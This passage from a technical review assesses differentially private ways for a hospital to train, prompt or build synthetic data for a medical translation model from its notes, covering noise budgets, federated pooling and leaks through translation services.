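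However, the private votes can hardly explain this gain. By the paper's formula, the noise has a standard deviation of about 9.7 votes. In predicting a paper's research area, where WASP gained 10 points, private texts vote only for candidates with the same label, so each of the 12 labels has about eight voters on average. Even if all eight voted for the same candidate, its count would be less than one standard deviation of the noise. When Zou and colleagues lowered epsilon to 1, which quadruples the noise, accuracy on predicting restaurant and shop ratings fell only from 61.2% to 60.9%, still three points above the method without private texts. Much of the gain probably comes from WASP's prompts. A run with random votes would test this.

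Zou and colleagues say that earlier versions of Private Evolution need at least thousands of private records. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PCEvolve*, report the same weakness in image generation. Other researchers have tried to reduce the noise or the number of steps:

- Chien, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MAPLE*, start from better candidates. They privately summarise the records in a table of attributes, then prompt the language model with this summary and 50 unprotected texts that people have donated. At epsilon 1, they used two voting rounds instead of eight, which roughly halves the noise. Their smallest dataset had about 8,400 records. For the hospital, 50 donated case reports might equal its entire corpus.
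- *DP-RFT* (2026) lets every private record score every candidate for similarity and adds noise to the total scores. It uses these scores as a reward to train the generator. The noise has to grow with the square root of the number of candidates, because one record now affects all the totals.
- *Private Text Generation by Seeding Large Language Model Prompts* (2025) needs only one prompt per synthetic text. In tests that included clinical text, classifiers trained on its output matched the accuracy of Aug-PE with about a tenth as many prompts.

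### New facts are harder to learn than style

Classification benchmarks say little about whether synthetic text can teach a model something new. Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026), in *ContinuousBench*, tested this with facts that their models could not have known: details of invented creatures, and news from after the models' training. Each corpus had about 200,000 training records, and each tested fact appeared in about 200 of them or, for news, at least 200. These are the shares of questions that Gemma 3 1B answered correctly:

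| Further training | Invented creatures | News |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| Text from Private Evolution, epsilon 10 | 0.2% | 9.2% |
| The real corpus, no privacy | 88.2% | 51.3% |

Private Evolution added no knowledge to the language model, because the votes were used only to choose among texts the model generated. If an abbreviation from the hospital's wards was not in the model's training data, the candidates will use it correctly only by chance.

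Generators trained with DP-SGD did poorly too. With the larger Gemma 3 4B, text from a private generator at epsilon 10 led to 3.9% accuracy on the invented creatures, compared with 92.5% for a generator trained without privacy. The private text still looked right, scoring 0.73 on MAUVE, a 0 to 1 measure of how closely two collections of text resemble each other, compared with 0.83 without privacy. Training the question-answering model directly with DP-SGD gave similarly low accuracy, so the use of synthetic text was not the only cause of the loss.

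This result does not follow from the definition of differential privacy, because at epsilon 10 the group privacy limit leaves ample room to learn a fact from 200 records. Liu and colleagues suggest that clipping may be responsible, since rare names and numbers tend to produce large gradients. On the news questions, private synthetic text began to help only when about 600 records supported the answer. Few medical terms could appear that often in a corpus of 1,065 sentence pairs.

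### Private prompting

A language model can also learn from a few examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters, which is called in-context learning. If the hospital put its notes directly into the prompt, the model might copy a patient's details into its answer. *Privacy-Preserving In-Context Learning for Large Language Models* (2023) instead combines the answers to several prompts and adds noise. A note that appears in only one prompt can change only one of those answers.

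For classification, each prompt's answer counts as a vote, and noise is added to the vote counts. For longer answers, an embedding model can convert each answer into a vector, and noise is added to the average of the vectors, as *ContextLeak* (2025) describes. The noisy average then has to be turned back into text. *Public Data Assisted Differentially Private In-Context Learning* (2025) does this by generating answers from prompts with public examples and finding those close to the private answers.

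For translation, the prompts could vote on one token at a time. If the hospital puts four sentence pairs in each prompt, the group size in *Differentially Private In-context Learning via Sampling Few-shot Mixed with Zero-shot Outputs* (2025), its 1,065 pairs fill about 266 prompts. Changing one pair can move one vote from one token to another, which shifts the vote counts by a distance of √2. To translate a single 30-token sentence at epsilon 1 and a delta of 10^-8, the noise needs a σ of about 40 votes. The right token will usually still win if nearly all the prompts agree. To translate 100 such sentences under the same total epsilon, σ has to be about 400, which is more than the roughly 266 votes cast for each token.

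The number of votes grows in proportion to N while the noise stays the same, so the relative error again falls as 1/N. But rare terms remain a problem. If ten sentences contain a local abbreviation, at most ten of the 266 prompts will show how to translate it. Ten votes would be too few to distinguish from noise of 40, even for a single sentence.

Translating with a trained model causes no further privacy loss, but in private prompting every answer uses the notes again and adds to the loss. With Gaussian noise, 100 answers at an epsilon of 1 each give a total epsilon of about 12. Published results can obscure this accumulation. *Differentially Private In-Context Learning with Nearest Neighbor Search* (2025) assumes that each client asks only one question. *Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (2025) compares its own method, at a total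 epsilon of 10, with methods that use an epsilon of 10 for every question.

The hospital could avoid repeated privacy loss by using private prompts only once, to generate a synthetic corpus. *Differentially Private Natural Language Models* (2023) describes a method that generates example texts token by token and reduces the noise by allowing only tokens to which the model assigns a high probability without the private data. Each token still uses part of the privacy budget. *SynBench* (2025) tested a related method on a dataset of 5,000 records, and the budget ran out before the method had generated enough text to represent the data. The paper concludes that such methods are suitable only for generating synthetic datasets much smaller than the original.

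Another way to incur the privacy loss only once is to write a reusable set of instructions. *DP-OPT* (2023) chooses the wording of one long text by a vote across hundreds of prompts. A short instruction could describe the style of the hospital's translations, but it could hardly include a whole vocabulary.

### Pooling notes from several hospitals

In federated learning, several data holders train one model without handing over their records. For example, each hospital in a group can compute clipped gradients on its own notes and send only their sum to a central server. *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (2021) points out that keeping records local does not give a formal privacy guarantee, because gradients and the finished model can still reveal individual records.

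The hospitals can get a differential privacy guarantee by adding noise to their sums before sending them and using secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server see only the total. Without secure aggregation, each hospital's message would need enough noise to protect its notes by itself. With it, ten hospitals can each add independent noise with a standard deviation of σC/√10, and the combined noise has the standard deviation of σC that DP-SGD requires.

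If each hospital has 1,065 notes, the ratio of whole-run noise to the largest possible signal at epsilon 1 changes as follows:

| Hospitals | Total notes | Ratio with secure aggregation | Ratio if each hospital adds full noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,065 | 83 | 83 |
| 10 | 10,650 | 8 | 26 |
| 83 | 88,395 | 1 | 9 |

Shared noise protects patients only if the other hospitals add their share. Each hospital also knows its own noise and can subtract it from the total, which removes about 5% of the noise when there are ten hospitals and about 29% when there are two.

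Federated training can protect individual notes or whole hospitals. If the hospitals clip each note's gradient, the guarantee covers one note, and N is the total number of notes. A patient with notes at two hospitals then has weaker protection. If the server instead treats each hospital's whole contribution as one record, N is the number of hospitals, so ten hospitals give an N of only 10.

Private Evolution can also use pooled data, because the hospitals only need to add up their votes. Zou and colleagues tested WASP with ten data holders and 300 texts in total, with privacy protection for each individual text. Accuracy on research areas rose from 35.0% with 100 texts to 40.5% with all 300, but on film reviews it rose only from 89.5% to 89.7%.

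Pooling helps most with what the hospitals have in common. If ten hospitals all use a drug name, it appears ten times as often in the training data, while the noise stays the same. An abbreviation that only one ward uses appears in the same few notes as before, so the limits on learning from few records still apply to it.

### What translation would require

Pooling appears to be the only one of these approaches that researchers have tried on translation. Igamberdiev and colleagues list several federated translation studies, but only the 2021 system that added Laplace noise uses differential privacy. *Federated Nearest Neighbor Machine Translation* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that combines a public translation model with an encrypted store of examples from all the data holders, and looks up similar examples there as it translates. The system needs only one round of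 communication and keeps good translation quality. But encryption protects only the stored examples, and a word looked up from a single patient's note could still influence a translation. Limiting that influence would require differential privacy.

Federated DP-SGD needs no change for sentence pairs, because each pair already has one gradient. Private prompts can include pairs as examples. Private Evolution is harder to adapt because each candidate would have to be a Spanish sentence with its English translation, and each rewrite would have to change both sides consistently. The voting would also have to favor correct translations. An embedding model might place two sentences about the same disease close together even if one names the wrong drug, so a candidate containing a generator error could easily get enough votes to be kept.

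According to *How to DP-fy Your Data*, the first pool can consist of public data similar to the private data instead of a language model's output. The hospital could start from human translations of published case reports and use its notes to vote for the most relevant ones. This would keep generator errors out of the first pool, and the hospital could skip the rewriting. But, as with privately weighting public datasets, the model would learn nothing from the hospital's own translations.

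### Using a public model without the private notes

A model that is never given the notes needs no privacy budget, and private training has to beat its score. In the MedCOD tests described earlier, Qwen2.5 scored 31.2 BLEU on medical text before fine-tuning.

Specialist terms are still a weakness of machine translation. *On the Use of LLMs for Specialised Terminology* (2026) describes terminology as a main difficulty of specialised translation in any field. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), experts judged 60 machine translations of Galen, a physician who wrote in Ancient Greek. Language models translated explanatory prose very well, but quality fell sharply in passages dense with rare terms. Spanish case notes should be easier to translate, because far more text is available for training in Spanish than in Ancient Greek.

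Tests of general medical ability are a poor substitute for tests of medical translation. *HealMed* (2026) compared 14 language models on medical tasks in nine languages and found that medical specialisation did not ensure good performance across languages. It mainly measured question answering, and it calls for separate tests of medical translation that check terminology and clinical nuance.

The hospital could also add entries from a public medical glossary to each prompt, which uses none of the privacy budget. A public glossary will not contain the ward's own abbreviations, which are the vocabulary that private training is least able to learn. Staff could list these from general knowledge instead of extracting them from the notes. The list would have no formal privacy guarantee, but it would not need to contain anything about a patient.

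If the hospital does not train on its notes, it can use all 1,065 pairs for testing. Publishing the average score at an epsilon of 0.1 would then add an error of about 0.9 points, compared with about 9 points for the validation set of 106 notes described earlier. The published score would be accurate enough to show whether a glossary raises it by five points.

### Text sent to a translation service

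Using a public model or training with a low epsilon does not protect a note that a doctor pastes into an online translation service. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Machine Translation at the Inference Stage* gives the example of the Norwegian oil company Statoil, which leaked a large amount of private information through an online translation tool.

The paper proposes removing sensitive names, places, organisations, times and quantities before the text leaves the user's computer. A separate module translates these items, and the system puts them back into the finished translation. The paper measures exposure as the share of sensitive words that remain, averaged over the text sent to the service and the translation it returns. A note with a low score may still identify a patient, for example by describing a rare disease.

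The same risk can arise while preparing a private model. In Aug-PE, the language model receives only synthetic text, so the hospital can use a commercial service if it runs the embedding model itself. Private prompting, however, puts real notes into the prompts. *MAPLE* used a commercial Gemini model to extract attributes from its texts, which were already public. A hospital that did the same would send every note to Google, even if the final synthetic text had an epsilon of 1. The hospital could avoid this by running an open model on its own computers.
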